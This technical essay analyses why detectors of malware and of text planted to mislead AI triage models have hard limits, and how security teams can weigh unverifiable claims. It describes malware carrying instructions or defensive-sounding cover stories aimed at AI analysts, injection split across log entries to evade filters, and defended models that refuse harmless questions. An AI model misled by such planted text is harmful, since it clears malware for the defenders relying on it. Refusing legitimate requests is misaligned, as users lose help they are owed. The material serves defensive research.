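Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that even a single virus can be impossible to detect without error. They described a virus that can replace part of itself with any program when it spreads. For every detector, one possible version of the virus therefore contains that detector, runs it on itself, and spreads only if the detector reports it as clean. No detector can be right about all versions of this virus, even if its developers have a sample and understand it completely. This holds even if the detector may confuse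 one virus with another, as long as it never flags an uninfected program.

### Why detection still works in practice

These proofs show only that every detector is wrong about some program, which somebody would have to build for the purpose. They don't show that mistakes are common. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Chess and White noted that no user would object if a detector flagged a harmless program that was nearly identical to a virus and existed on nobody's computer. They saw no reason to think that their own virus couldn't be adequately detected.

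A detector can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering that it doesn't know. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool that compared programs with templates of malicious behavior and answered either "yes" or "don't know". It recognized all 14 variants of two email worm families, but a limitation in the prototype made it miss all seven variants of a third. It raised no false alarms on the harmless programs it could process. Another tool searched malware for behavior that starts only under certain conditions, such as a particular date. Finding all such behavior is impossible, as is finding all viruses, but the tool succeeded on every sample in its test, taking 2 to 28 minutes each. These tests were small, but they show that a problem can have a useful solution even when a perfect one is impossible.

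The proofs also assume that programs have unlimited time and memory. With fixed limits, several of the impossible problems become solvable in principle, but some of these limited versions are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

Chess and White advised dismissing any claim that a product detects all possible viruses, known and unknown. This also applies to products built on language models, because a language model is a program too. For a SOC, the impossibility proofs are mainly a reason to have an "unknown" or "suspicious" label and someone to examine the files that receive it.

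### The overlap between attacks and ordinary items

Most of a detector's mistakes have a more ordinary cause. Some attacks look like harmless items, at least in the features that the detector can see. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups by their total variation distance. Let *P*(*A*) be the share of malicious items that fall in some set *A* of possible observations, and *Q*(*A*) the share of benign items that do. The distance *d* is the largest gap between these shares for any choice of *A*:

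*d* = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

The sum runs over every possible observation *x*. The distance is 0 if the two groups look exactly alike and 1 if no observation occurs in both.

A detector flags some set of observations. If *A* is that set, *P*(*A*) is the detector's true-positive rate, or recall, and *Q*(*A*) is its false-positive rate. It follows directly from the definition that

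true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ *d*

If the distance is 0.1 and the detector may flag 1% of benign items, it can catch at most 11% of attacks. Much of the recent work on this limit concerns detectors of AI-written essays, but the mathematics is the same. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives an example with a distance of 0.05, where a false-positive rate of 1% limits detection to 6%.

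An invented case shows how a detector could reach 11%:

| What the detector sees | Benign items | Malicious items |
|---|---|---|
| A sign that only attacks have | 0% | 10% |
| A sign equally common in both groups | 1% | 1% |
| Nothing unusual | 99% | 89% |

The distance is half the sum of 10%, 0% and 10%, or 0.1. A detector that flags everything in the first two rows catches 11% of attacks and flags 1% of benign items.

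A detector can also do much worse at the same distance. Suppose the only sign of an attack appears in 60% of malicious items and 50% of benign ones. The distance is again 0.1, but flagging every item with the sign would flag half of all benign items. To keep false alarms at 1% of benign items, the detector could flag only one in 50 of the items with the sign, chosen at random. It would then catch just 1.2% of attacks, far below the ceiling set by the distance.

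The limit also applies to other measures of accuracy. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that a detector's AUC cannot exceed ½ + *d* − *d*²/2, and that a detector can reach this value for some pairs of groups. At a distance of 0.1, the maximum AUC is 0.595, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that if half of all items are malicious, even the best possible detector has an error rate of (1 − *d*)/2, or 45% at the same distance. A better model may come closer to the limit, but changing the limit requires different evidence.

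Defenders can't easily measure the distance. According to Garland, if a classifier reaches accuracy *a* on equal numbers of items from both groups, the distance is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 90% would show that the distance is at least 0.8 for the attacks tested. But low accuracy doesn't prove that the distance is small, since another classifier might do better. The attacker can also change the distance at any time by writing different attacks, so a measurement on last month's phishing emails is only a rough guide to next month's.

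### What an attacker cannot copy

A malicious email can contain exactly the same words as an honest one, and a detector that examines only those words cannot distinguish the two. To succeed, however, a phishing email has to get the recipient to open a link, send a reply or make a payment. Malware has to do something such as read saved passwords or accept commands from another computer, so it cannot copy a harmless program in every property, including behavior, without becoming harmless itself.

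This keeps the distance above zero for a detector that can observe the action. Suppose that 90% of phishing pages, but only 2% of genuine login pages, send passwords to a domain that the brand on the page does not own. The distance is then at least 0.88, even if the pages have identical text.

The distance will rarely reach 1, because legitimate software and email do many of the same things. Backup programs read and encrypt large numbers of files, remote-support tools run commands sent from elsewhere, and real banks ask customers to log in. Attacks can also temporarily hide their actions. If malware stays inactive in a sandbox, the distance between it and harmless programs there may be close to zero.

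In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) answered Sadasivan and colleagues by showing that a small distance limits a detector less when it has several samples from one source. The distance between the two sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Garland summarizes the number needed for reliable detection at a distance *d* as proportional to 1/*d*², which suggests on the order of 100 samples at a distance of 0.1.

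A SOC could benefit from this by judging all of an account's activity together, as some alert systems do. But the calculation assumes the samples are independent. A hundred copies of the same email give a detector little more information about its wording than one copy, although the number of copies may itself be informative.

### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

Detection also depends on how much computation a defender has available. A file may contain all the evidence needed for a correct verdict but take too long to analyze. The best-known theorem on this subject limits how well someone can disguise a program rather than how well a defender can analyze it.

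In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked whether a tool could perfectly disguise any program. The disguised program would have to do the same thing as the original and be a "virtual black box", meaning that no one could efficiently learn more from its code than from running it and observing its output.

They proved that no tool can do this for every program. Their proof constructs a family of programs with two properties:

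- Anyone who has a working version of the program, however disguised, can quickly reconstruct the original code.
- Someone who can only run the program cannot efficiently reconstruct the code, and can't even guess one particular bit of it noticeably better than chance.

The disguised code therefore always reveals something that running the program does not. Like most of modern cryptography, the construction assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The result holds even if the disguising tool has unlimited computing time or the disguised program may occasionally give a different output from the original.

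The theorem is only slightly reassuring for malware analysts. Barak and colleagues describe the programs in their proof as somewhat contrived, and the theorem offers no method for reading other disguised programs. It also doesn't rule out weaker forms of obfuscation. Cryptographers have since proposed ways to achieve one of these, though the early versions were much too slow for real software. Malware authors can succeed without a mathematical guarantee if their disguise costs more to remove than a triage system will spend on one file. In Elastic Security Labs' tests, some existing methods already did.

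Even perfect obfuscation would not make malware undetectable. A virtual black box hides how a program works but not what it does, so a sandbox could still record a stolen password leaving the computer. Malware that waits for a secret input before acting would be much harder to detect. An analyst who could only run the program would have to guess the input, and ordinary testing might never reveal the harmful behavior.

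### Detecting that someone has tampered with an item

A defender might try to detect whether someone has altered a file to mislead the model, instead of judging whether the file is malicious. Researchers have studied this kind of detection mainly in image recognition, where a small change to a picture can make a neural network misidentify it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers used the same kind of attack when they added bytes to malware to fool MalConv.

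Detecting such changes proved harder than many researchers expected. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten proposed detectors and evaded all of them. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which defense was in use.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found a mathematical reason for suspicion about such detectors. Imagine a detector that can either label an input or reject it as altered. It labels an original input correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either rejects it or still gives the right label. Tramèr showed that anyone with this detector could build a classifier that never rejects anything and gives the right label for every change up to ε/2. The classifier works in two steps:

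1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something the detector accepts, and use the label of that.

The search always finds something, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered input and the detector accepts the original. Anything else it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that withstands changes up to ε.

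The search would take far too long for practical use, but the theorem is still useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the reported results of 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one detector's reported 75% accuracy under attack implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes half as large, when the best existing classifier had 30% accuracy against changes of that size. Tramèr thinks the main reason for these results is that most of the tests did not include an adaptive attacker.

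The theorem shows that a very good detector would imply a very good, though slow, classifier. It does not prove that detection is impossible, or even that it must be slow, and nobody knows whether unlimited search time makes such classifiers easier to build. The theorem also requires a measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Tramèr notes that the usual way of measuring a patch stuck onto an image fails this requirement.

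The theorem applies only loosely to malware triage. A defender could count the bytes that differ between two files, but an attacker has no fixed limit on changes, and one added paragraph can alter the apparent meaning of everything else. Triage also has an advantage over image recognition, because a system that notices tampering can send the file to an analyst without working out the right label. The experience with image detectors is still a good reason to distrust a high detection rate measured only on attacks written before the defense existed.

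### Is text written for AI always detectable?

Fetterman, who reported the Talos census, argues that text written for AI analysts must be plaintext and is therefore always detectable. He advises building AI tools to treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

The argument is partly right. Encryption that hides a message from a scanner also hides it from the model, so a detector that receives the model's exact input can read everything the model reads. That input must include any text an AI agent itself decodes during the analysis. A command also has to tell the model to do something, which gives a detector a feature the attacker can't remove.

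A detector may be able to read a text but fail to recognize it as an attack. The filters in Shah's log tests missed nearly all the planted texts, even though they were readable. A detector also can't flag every sentence addressed to an AI, because harmless programs that use language models contain instructions for them too.

Cover stories like the one Choi and colleagues tested are a greater difficulty for Fetterman's claim, because they contain no commands and can resemble the honest documentation of a security product. His category covers only instructions, so the claim may be true of the malware he counted but give little protection against malware that contains only a cover story. As in Canale's log tests, a model can treat such text as evidence and still be misled by it.

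Claude Opus 4.7 detected some cover stories because they sounded defensive. But an attack can work without sounding defensive, whereas a command has to ask for something. As false text becomes more like honest text, a detector that sees only the text must eventually flag both or neither. A digital signature or the program's behavior can still distinguish a malicious file from a benign one.

An aggressive text detector would hurt makers of genuine security software most. Garland proves that a detector's false-positive rate for any group is at least its true-positive rate minus the distance between that group and the attacks. If the distance between cover stories and the text in real security products were 0.1, a detector that caught 80% of the cover stories would flag at least 70% of the real products. If these products made up 1% of a company's harmless files, they might add only 0.7 percentage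 points to the overall false-positive rate, so the problem would be easy to miss in that figure.

### How many false alarms a text detector can afford

The share of false alarms among flagged items depends heavily on how common attacks are. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of its targets and wrongly flags 5% of other items. If half of all items are targets, 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are targets, about 16% of its flags are correct.

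Malware with messages for AI analysts makes up far less than 1% of submitted files. Even the generous estimate of 8,400 samples in 19 months comes to about 15 of the two million files VirusTotal receives each day. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag roughly 20,000 files a day. For half of its flags to be correct, a detector would have to catch all 15 and wrongly flag no more than about seven files in a million.

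A detector can have a much higher false-positive rate and still be useful if it examines only files that already look suspicious. Suppose other checks select 300 files a day at a large company, and ten of them contain text meant to mislead the model. With a false-positive rate of 3%, the detector would wrongly flag about nine of the other 290 files. If it caught most of the ten, about half of its flags would be correct.

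The share of attacks a detector can catch also depends on how many false alarms analysts can review. If a flag only prevents the model from closing a file by itself, a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. A team that receives 10,000 files a day, spends ten minutes on each flagged file and can spare two hours a day could review 12 files, or 0.12% of the total. That would be a reasonable limit on the false-positive rate of a detector applied to every file. If the total variation distance between the text of attacks and the text of harmless files were only 0.1, a detector with that false-positive rate could catch at most 10.12% of the attacks.

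## How to weigh evidence that may be written to deceive

When honest and false descriptions look alike, a detector that sees only the text cannot separate them. A triage system still has to decide how much a description should count. Bayes' rule answers this in terms of odds. If a file is as likely to be malicious as benign, the odds of malice are 1 to 1, and each new clue changes them:

new odds of malice = old odds × (share of malicious files with the clue ÷ share of benign files with the clue)

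The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Malice becomes less likely if the ratio is below 1 and more likely if it is above 1. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a clue neutral if it is equally likely in every case, because it leaves beliefs unchanged.

### What an origin claim is worth

Suppose some files contain text naming a well-known company as their source, and others carry a digital signature that software has validated. The table uses invented figures and starts from even odds.

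| Clue | Benign files with it | Malicious files with it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin claim, rarely copied | 30% | 3% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Origin claim, copied as often as honest authors use it | 30% | 30% | 1 | 50% |
| Origin claim, copied by most attackers | 30% | 60% | 2 | 67% |
| Validated signature | 60% | 2% | 0.03 | 3% |

The claim has the same wording in the first three rows, but its value as evidence changes because attackers have learned that it helps them. A model exposed mostly to honest claims may still treat the claim as strong reassurance after it has become a sign of malice.

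This change doesn't require every attacker to adapt. If 28% of attackers always add the claim and the rest include it 3% of the time, about 30% of malicious files contain it, and it no longer distinguishes malicious files from benign ones.

More claims from the same source also add little evidence, because an attacker who writes a false company name can write a matching product name and description too. If the three claims were treated as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, their combined ratio would be 0.001, enough to lower the probability of malice from 50% to 0.1%. To avoid this error, Santos-Grueiro's rule grouped evidence by origin before counting it.

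### Costly signals

The signature in the table is better evidence than the claim because attackers find it harder to obtain. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why such differences in difficulty matter. In its model, an employer can see applicants' education but cannot tell how productive they are before hiring them. Education distinguishes the applicants only if the less productive ones need more money, time or effort to get it.

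In Spence's example, each worker in the first group is worth 1 to the employer and each worker in the second is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs a worker in the first group *y* and a worker in the second *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

- The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, so *y*\* must be above 1.
- The more productive workers get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so *y*\* must be below 2.

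A triage model should give more weight to evidence that is harder for an attacker to produce than for an honest developer. "Job Market Signaling" (Spence, 1973) illustrates why with two groups of workers whom an employer can't tell apart. Workers in the first group are worth 1 to the employer and those in the second are worth 2, while *y* units of education cost the first group *y* and the second *y*/2. If the employer pays 2 to anyone who meets an education requirement between 1 and 2, and pays 1 to everyone else, only the second group gets the education. If education cost both groups *y*/2, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing from it. A sentence in a program's version field is uninformative for the same reason, since an attacker can write it as easily as an honest developer.

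Spence also distinguishes signals, which people can change, from indices, which they cannot. He counts age as an index because, although it changes, people can't change it at will. A web domain's age seems similar, except that a phisher can buy an old domain.

Spence's signaling model fits triage least well in what each side stands to gain. In the model, both groups earn the same reward for meeting the requirement, but a benign verdict may be worth far more to a ransomware group than to a small software company. Suppose a code-signing certificate costs an honest company $300 and an attacker $5,000, including the cost of setting up a false business. That would deter an attacker who expects to make $2,000 but not one who expects to make $500,000, and one certificate can sign many files. Microsoft reports that attackers have impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates,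 and that the LockerGoga ransomware of 2019 carried a trusted signature.

Spence's employer also learns how productive people are after hiring them, and corrects any mistaken beliefs. A SOC often doesn't find out that a file it cleared was malicious. Suppose it receives 1,000 malicious files, 600 of them with the false origin claim, and 1,000 benign files, 300 of them with a true one. If the model clears 500 of the 600 and nobody rechecks them, the SOC will record only 100 of the 900 files with the claim (11%) as malicious, when 600 (67%) were. A model trained on those records would give the claim even more weight as evidence that a file is benign.

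### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows something the receiver needs to know before acting. It finds that the sender's messages can be more informative when the two parties want more similar outcomes.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), describes a case closer to triage, in which the sender always wants the same one of two actions. Messages then carry no information in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior. If some wording made a model judge more files benign, every attacker would use it, and it would stop distinguishing malicious files from benign ones. Honest developers also want a benign verdict, so even their true statements would provide no evidence.

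Real attackers are not in equilibrium. Most malware contains no message for an AI analyst, and many attackers have probably never considered what such a model reads. Claims that are easy to fake can therefore remain informative for a while, as in the first row of the table. Lying can also be difficult, because an attacker's story has to fit the rest of the file. Wolitzky mentions models in which lying carries a penalty or some senders always tell the truth.

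Cheap talk theory also assumes that the receiver knows what the sender wants and reasons correctly from that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on the cover story that Choi and colleagues tested did not fit this assumption at all. The theory is therefore useful for judging how much weight a claim deserves, but it is a poor predictor of how much weight a particular model will give it.

In another respect the theory is too pessimistic, because it assumes the receiver cannot commit to a response before hearing the message. A security team can commit by writing a rule in advance that no unverified claim will close a case. Wolitzky notes that more outcomes are possible when the receiver can commit.

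Some messages are easier to believe than others, even when anyone could send them with no effort. Wolitzky points out that when senders want to seem better than they are, one can credibly "confess" to being the worst type, because no other type would gain from saying so. Similarly, a developer has no obvious reason to falsely describe a program as a password stealer, but someone else could have written the description to get the program blocked.

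### Verifiable facts and silence

Milgrom considered a salesman who can withhold any of the facts he has about a product but cannot misstate them, perhaps because of advertising laws or because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume the missing facts are very unfavorable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

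For example, four sellers have products worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each can prove what their product is worth. If they all stay silent, buyers will pay the average, 2.5, so the seller of the best product proves its value. The average for the other three is then 2, so the seller of the product worth 3 proves its value too. Buyers would then pay 1.5 for either of the last two, so the seller of the product worth 2 does the same, and only the seller of the product worth 1 gains nothing by proving its value.

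A missing signature can also be evidence, for the same reason. In the earlier table, 40% of benign files and 98% of malicious ones have no validated signature. The lack of a validated signature therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which raises the probability of malice from 50% to 71%.

A missing signature is much stronger evidence of deception when a file claims to come from a company that could easily have signed it. Suppose a company signs 99% of its programs, and 98% of files that falsely use its name lack its signature. If the claim is initially as likely to be true as false, a missing signature raises the probability that it is false from 50% to about 99%. The claim is useful, even though it proves nothing by itself, because it gives the defender something specific to check.

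Treating missing proof as a sign of deceit is unfair to honest people who have none to offer. Signing costs money, so many small developers don't sign their software, and a new customer has no past correspondence with the company they are emailing. Milgrom's result doesn't hold in such cases, because disclosure isn't free and the reader can't tell a withheld fact from one that never existed. The defender may also be at fault, because if the evidence builder never checked for a signature, its absence from the model's input isn't evidence about the file.

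### Strategic classification

A rule that works on past files may fail once attackers can study it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) treats this as a game between a Jury, which chooses a classifier, and a Contestant, who can then change features but incurs a penalty for doing so. The Jury should choose a classifier that will work after those changes.

Suppose that a triage system gives files points for signs of being harmless and clears any file with at least 50. Harmless files have at least 70 points, and malware starts with at most 40. An attacker can buy points for $100 each, and a benign verdict is worth $2,000, so buying up to 20 points is worthwhile. Malware that starts with 30 or more points will get through. If the system's threshold is raised to 65, no malware can profitably reach it, and harmless files still pass. But if points come from text that costs nothing to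 write, attackers can reach any threshold.

This approach requires a defender to estimate how much each change would cost an attacker, and those costs can fall quickly. A language model can now write a plausible story for almost nothing. A stricter threshold may also force some honest developers to spend money, such as the developer of a harmless program that has 60 points in the example and would need five more.

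Finding the best classifier can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, although the Jury knows the correct label of every item. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this by showing that, under a standard assumption about computing, no fast method can always find even a rule that merely beats similar rules. These results describe worst cases, and Hardt and colleagues treat one simple class of cost functions, called separable, as an exception. A defender can also get much of the benefit without finding the best classifier, by giving no credit for features that an attacker can change without effort.

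### The one-way rule

A triage system can let attacker-written text raise suspicion but never lower it, by treating any likelihood ratio below 1 from such text as exactly 1. The origin claim would then leave the probability of malice at 50%, even while few attackers copied it. The validated signature, which is independent evidence, could still lower the probability to 3%.

Researchers had already built this rule into older malware classifiers. A classifier is monotonic if increasing any feature can never lower its malware score. If *x* ≤ *x′* means that every feature of *x′* is at least as large as the same feature of *x*, and *f* is the score, then

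*x* ≤ *x′* implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*)

An attacker who can only add features therefore cannot turn a malicious verdict into a benign one, no matter how many they add or how well they know the classifier. The padding that defeated many spam filters does not work here.

The guarantee depends on choosing the right features. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) assessed how easily an attacker could change each of 13 categories of feature. They removed five, including header metadata and network addresses, mostly because attackers could change them freely. They kept imported functions, for example, because malware can easily import a function it doesn't need but may stop working without one it uses.

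They also kept signatures as evidence by recording the absence of a trusted signature as a suspicious feature. Attackers can easily remove a signature, but that only raises the suspicion score, and they have difficulty obtaining one. A signer counted as trusted only if it had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and had passed a manual check.

Microsoft put monotonic models into its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. These models ignore signing certificates altogether because attackers had obtained so many by fraud. Whether a signature is safe to use as independent evidence can therefore vary between defenders, depending on how often attackers get them.

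*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to records of what a program does when it runs. Each new line in the record can raise the estimated chance of malware but never lower it, so a program can't offset a suspicious action with many ordinary ones afterwards.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes two ways to build a robust classifier. A defender can use any kind of classifier with only features that attackers find hard to change, or a monotonic classifier with features that attackers can only increase. The paper also proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one after suitable processing of its features.

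### What the rule costs in accuracy

Incer and colleagues tested their monotonic classifier on Windows programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. They trained it on older scans and tested it on newer ones, at five dates. An ordinary classifier that used every feature detected 74.6% of the malware on average, with 0.9% false positives. The monotonic classifier detected 61.9%, with 1.0% false positives. It also used fewer features, so these results don't separate the effect of the monotonic constraint on accuracy from the effect of removing features.

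Using both classifiers, and flagging a file if either one did, recovered most of the lost detections. One such combination detected 73% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. The monotonic classifier caught 56% of the malware, and attackers could not hide those files by adding features. The ordinary classifier caught another 17%, which attackers might be able to hide that way. Microsoft also runs its monotonic models alongside ordinary ones. The monotonic models detect less malware overall, but one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches.

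In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured the loss in detection performance on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained detectors on the first year and updated them every month. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with no attack, over the last 30 months of the data.

| Type of detector | Ordinary version | One-way version | Share of F1 lost |
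|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| The researchers' own design (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

The researchers then simulated attacks that added pieces of harmless apps to malware. The strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the detector, got at least 95% of the previously detected malware past every ordinary detector but one. No attack got anything past a one-way detector.

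MalSets loses less accuracy partly because it keeps the strongest evidence for each property it has learned, instead of adding up all the evidence. It can also use feature names that did not exist when it was trained. Its one-way version did slightly better than ordinary LightGBM, so a good design can make up for much of the accuracy lost to the one-way rule.

Retraining narrowed the gap between the ordinary and one-way versions of MalSets under attack. When analysts labeled 400 uncertain apps a month, including altered malware, the ordinary version reached an F1 of 36.7% against attackers who stopped as soon as an app passed as benign, and 30.3% against attackers who continued until the app was also unlikely to be selected for labeling. The one-way version stayed at 38.4% in both cases. Its advantage was small in the first case, but its score did not depend on analysts finding examples of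 the attack.

Neither study covers an attacker who removes or disguises incriminating features. A monotonic classifier also can't detect malware that differs from harmless software only by lacking a reassuring feature, unless the absence is itself a feature, as the absence of a signature is for Incer and colleagues.

### Applying the rule to a language model

Programmers can build the one-way constraint into a numerical classifier, but an instruction to a language model does not guarantee it. Choi and colleagues found this when they told Gemini to verify the file's claims.

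A system can enforce the rule from outside the model by asking for two verdicts, one with the attacker's descriptive text and one without, and keeping the more severe. The text then couldn't make the final verdict milder than the one the model gave without it. This would double the number of requests, and random variation between the two answers would add false alarms. Someone would also have to decide what counts as descriptive text, since function names and strings can both describe a program and reveal what it does.

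In the *TRIAGE-CPG* test, metadata almost halved the false positives. A strict one-way rule would have prevented that improvement, which came from letting text that an attacker could have written count toward a benign verdict.

### Objections to the one-way rule

The main practical objection to ignoring a file's description of itself is that most such descriptions are true. As long as attackers rarely copy a claim, ignoring it discards useful evidence and sends more harmless files to analysts. A team could accept such claims for low-risk files and monitor how often malware contains them, but it would have to measure this on files it had checked independently. Otherwise, it would record successful attacks as benign.

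The rule does the most harm to legitimate software and pages whose suspicious features have a legitimate purpose. Suppose that 1% of files are malicious, and that recording keystrokes is 25 times as common in malicious files as in benign ones. A program that records keystrokes has a 20% chance of being malicious. If it is a genuine security product, its explanation for recording keystrokes is true, but the rule doesn't allow the explanation to lower that figure. A validated signature with the earlier ratio would lower it to 0.8%, but a small company's unsigned security tool would stay at 20%.

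Genuine phishing training pages have a similar problem. Greater distrust can also cause many more false alarms on ordinary websites, as it did for Gemma 3 in the study by Koide and colleagues.

Someone might also plant suspicious text to make a harmless item look malicious. Incer and colleagues assume that attackers have less reason to do this than to hide malware. That is probably true of most malware authors, but a company might want a rival's program blocked, and an intruder might want analysts to investigate an innocent employee. Planting the text doesn't always require access to the item. A stranger can post a comment on a harmless web page or type someone else's username into a login form.

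Monotonic classifiers are especially vulnerable to framing, in which an attacker makes a harmless item look malicious, because the item's harmless features can't offset the malicious ones the attacker adds. By definition, a harmless app given every feature of a malicious one would score at least as high. Herzog and colleagues also warn that attackers could add malicious features to benign samples to corrupt the data used for retraining. Incer and colleagues exclude such attacks from their study.

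A sensible compromise is to let text alone send an item for further checks, but to require independent evidence before blocking or deleting it. If 1% of files are malicious, a clue twice as common in malicious files as in harmless ones raises the probability to only about 2%, so automatically deleting every file with that clue would be wrong about 98% of the time. An attacker could still trigger needless checks, but could not get a rival's program removed with a few sentences.

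### When independent evidence is missing

The model often can't check a plausible explanation, and it should then report the explanation as a claim. Suppose an unsigned program encrypts many files and describes itself as a well-known company's backup tool. The model should report that the program encrypts files and claims to be the company's tool, but that no signature supports the claim. It should add that a match with a copy from the company's website would support the claim, and that sending encryption keys to an unknown server would count against it.

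The report's wording matters because analysts rely on it, as Bono's experiment showed. If the report simply calls the program a backup tool, it presents the attacker's claim as the defender's own finding.

The model should also be able to abstain, giving no verdict on whether the file is malicious. An abstention helps only if it leads to further action. Choi and colleagues rank "unknown" between benign and suspicious because, in their view, an abstention prompts no immediate action from an analyst.

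Whether to close a file or check it further depends on the costs of each choice. Suppose that a review takes 10 minutes and a missed attack costs 100 hours of work. A review is then worthwhile if the probability of malice is above 10 ÷ 6,000, or about 0.17%. If 1% of all files are malicious, the treatment of an origin claim decides the outcome:

| Evidence | Probability of malice | Better choice |
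|---|---|---|
| Origin claim, trusted at the old ratio of 0.1 | 0.10% | Close |
| Origin claim, treated as neutral | 1% | Check further |
| Validated signature | 0.03% | Close |

People could not do all of these checks themselves. With 10,000 files a day and the signature rates used earlier, about 4,060 files would have no validated signature, and reviewing them would take almost 680 hours. Software therefore has to look for other independent evidence first, by running each file in a sandbox or checking whether the company's own staff installed it. If this settled 98% of the cases, people could review the remaining 80 or so files in less than 14 hours.

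A little human review can help if it goes to the right files. Incer and colleagues cite earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which a classifier detected 72% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 89% when it could refer a small number of files to a human analyst. That study did not involve attackers who adapted to the classifier. When attackers do adapt, a model's confidence is a poor basis for choosing which files to refer, because a good cover story can make the model confident in a wrong verdict. It is better to refer files when no independent evidence supports a benign verdict, and ordinary software can check for that without relying on the model's judgment.

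## Designing and testing a triage system under attack

A triage system can fail when planted text misleads the model, when a tool drops the record of who wrote a passage, or when software acts on a wrong verdict. A layered design puts a safeguard at each of these points, so an attack has to get past every safeguard to succeed. Every layer misses some attacks, and some layers also discard evidence or create extra work.

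### Hidden text and the source of each field

The evidence builder selects what the model reads. Deleting text that a human recipient would never see keeps hidden commands away from the model, but it may also discard the clearest sign of an attack. Deleting hidden text doesn't help with strings inside a program, which have no visible version to compare them with.

Models trained to resist prompt injection may also ignore text they are supposed to process. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) describes a test for this with 1,168 examples. In one, the model must list the universities mentioned in a document that also contains a question about which state Stanford is in. If the model answers "California", it has obeyed the question. If it lists Stanford, it has treated the question as data, and if it leaves Stanford out, it has ignored the question.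 Most tests of defenses would count either list as a success.

| Model and defense | Did not obey planted text | Kept planted text as data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that none of the 48 combinations of model and defense did well on both security and fidelity. Further training raised the share of text that one combination kept in editing tasks from 46.5% to 83.2%, and it still almost never obeyed instructions embedded in the text. The paper concludes that no fixed choice between processing and filtering suits every use, because the harm from each kind of mistake varies by setting. It did not test adaptive attacks.

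In triage, hidden text can mislead the model if it is left in, but deleting it without a record can discard evidence of an attack. A reasonable compromise is to have ordinary software remove the hidden text from the copy the model reads and record that it was there, so that fixed rules or an analyst can still use that information.

The evidence builder should also label each piece of text with its source, and later tools should keep the label. Seer lost this information when it passed an attacker's text to Cursor as Seer's own finding. In Pandey and Bhujang's log tests, marking fields as untrusted cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. They also recommend showing analysts the source of each field. But a label is little help to a filter that checks one log entry at a time. Karanjai and colleagues spread planted text over several entries to evade such filters, and these attacks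 succeeded 76.4% of the time.

### Detectors of injected text

Some systems place a detector in front of the model to find injected text. Developers usually train detectors on examples of attacks and harmless text, so a detector can learn shortcuts, as MalConv did with programs. Li, Yu and colleagues found such shortcuts both in models trained to resist attacks and in separate detectors (*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, 2026).

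Researchers gave language models two harmless questions in one request. A version of Llama 3 trained with a defense called StruQ refused 6% of general-knowledge questions when they came first and 90% when they came second. The original model refused 4% of those that came second. StruQ's training had apparently led the model to associate attacks with text late in the input. The defended models also did worse on subjects that their security training had not covered.

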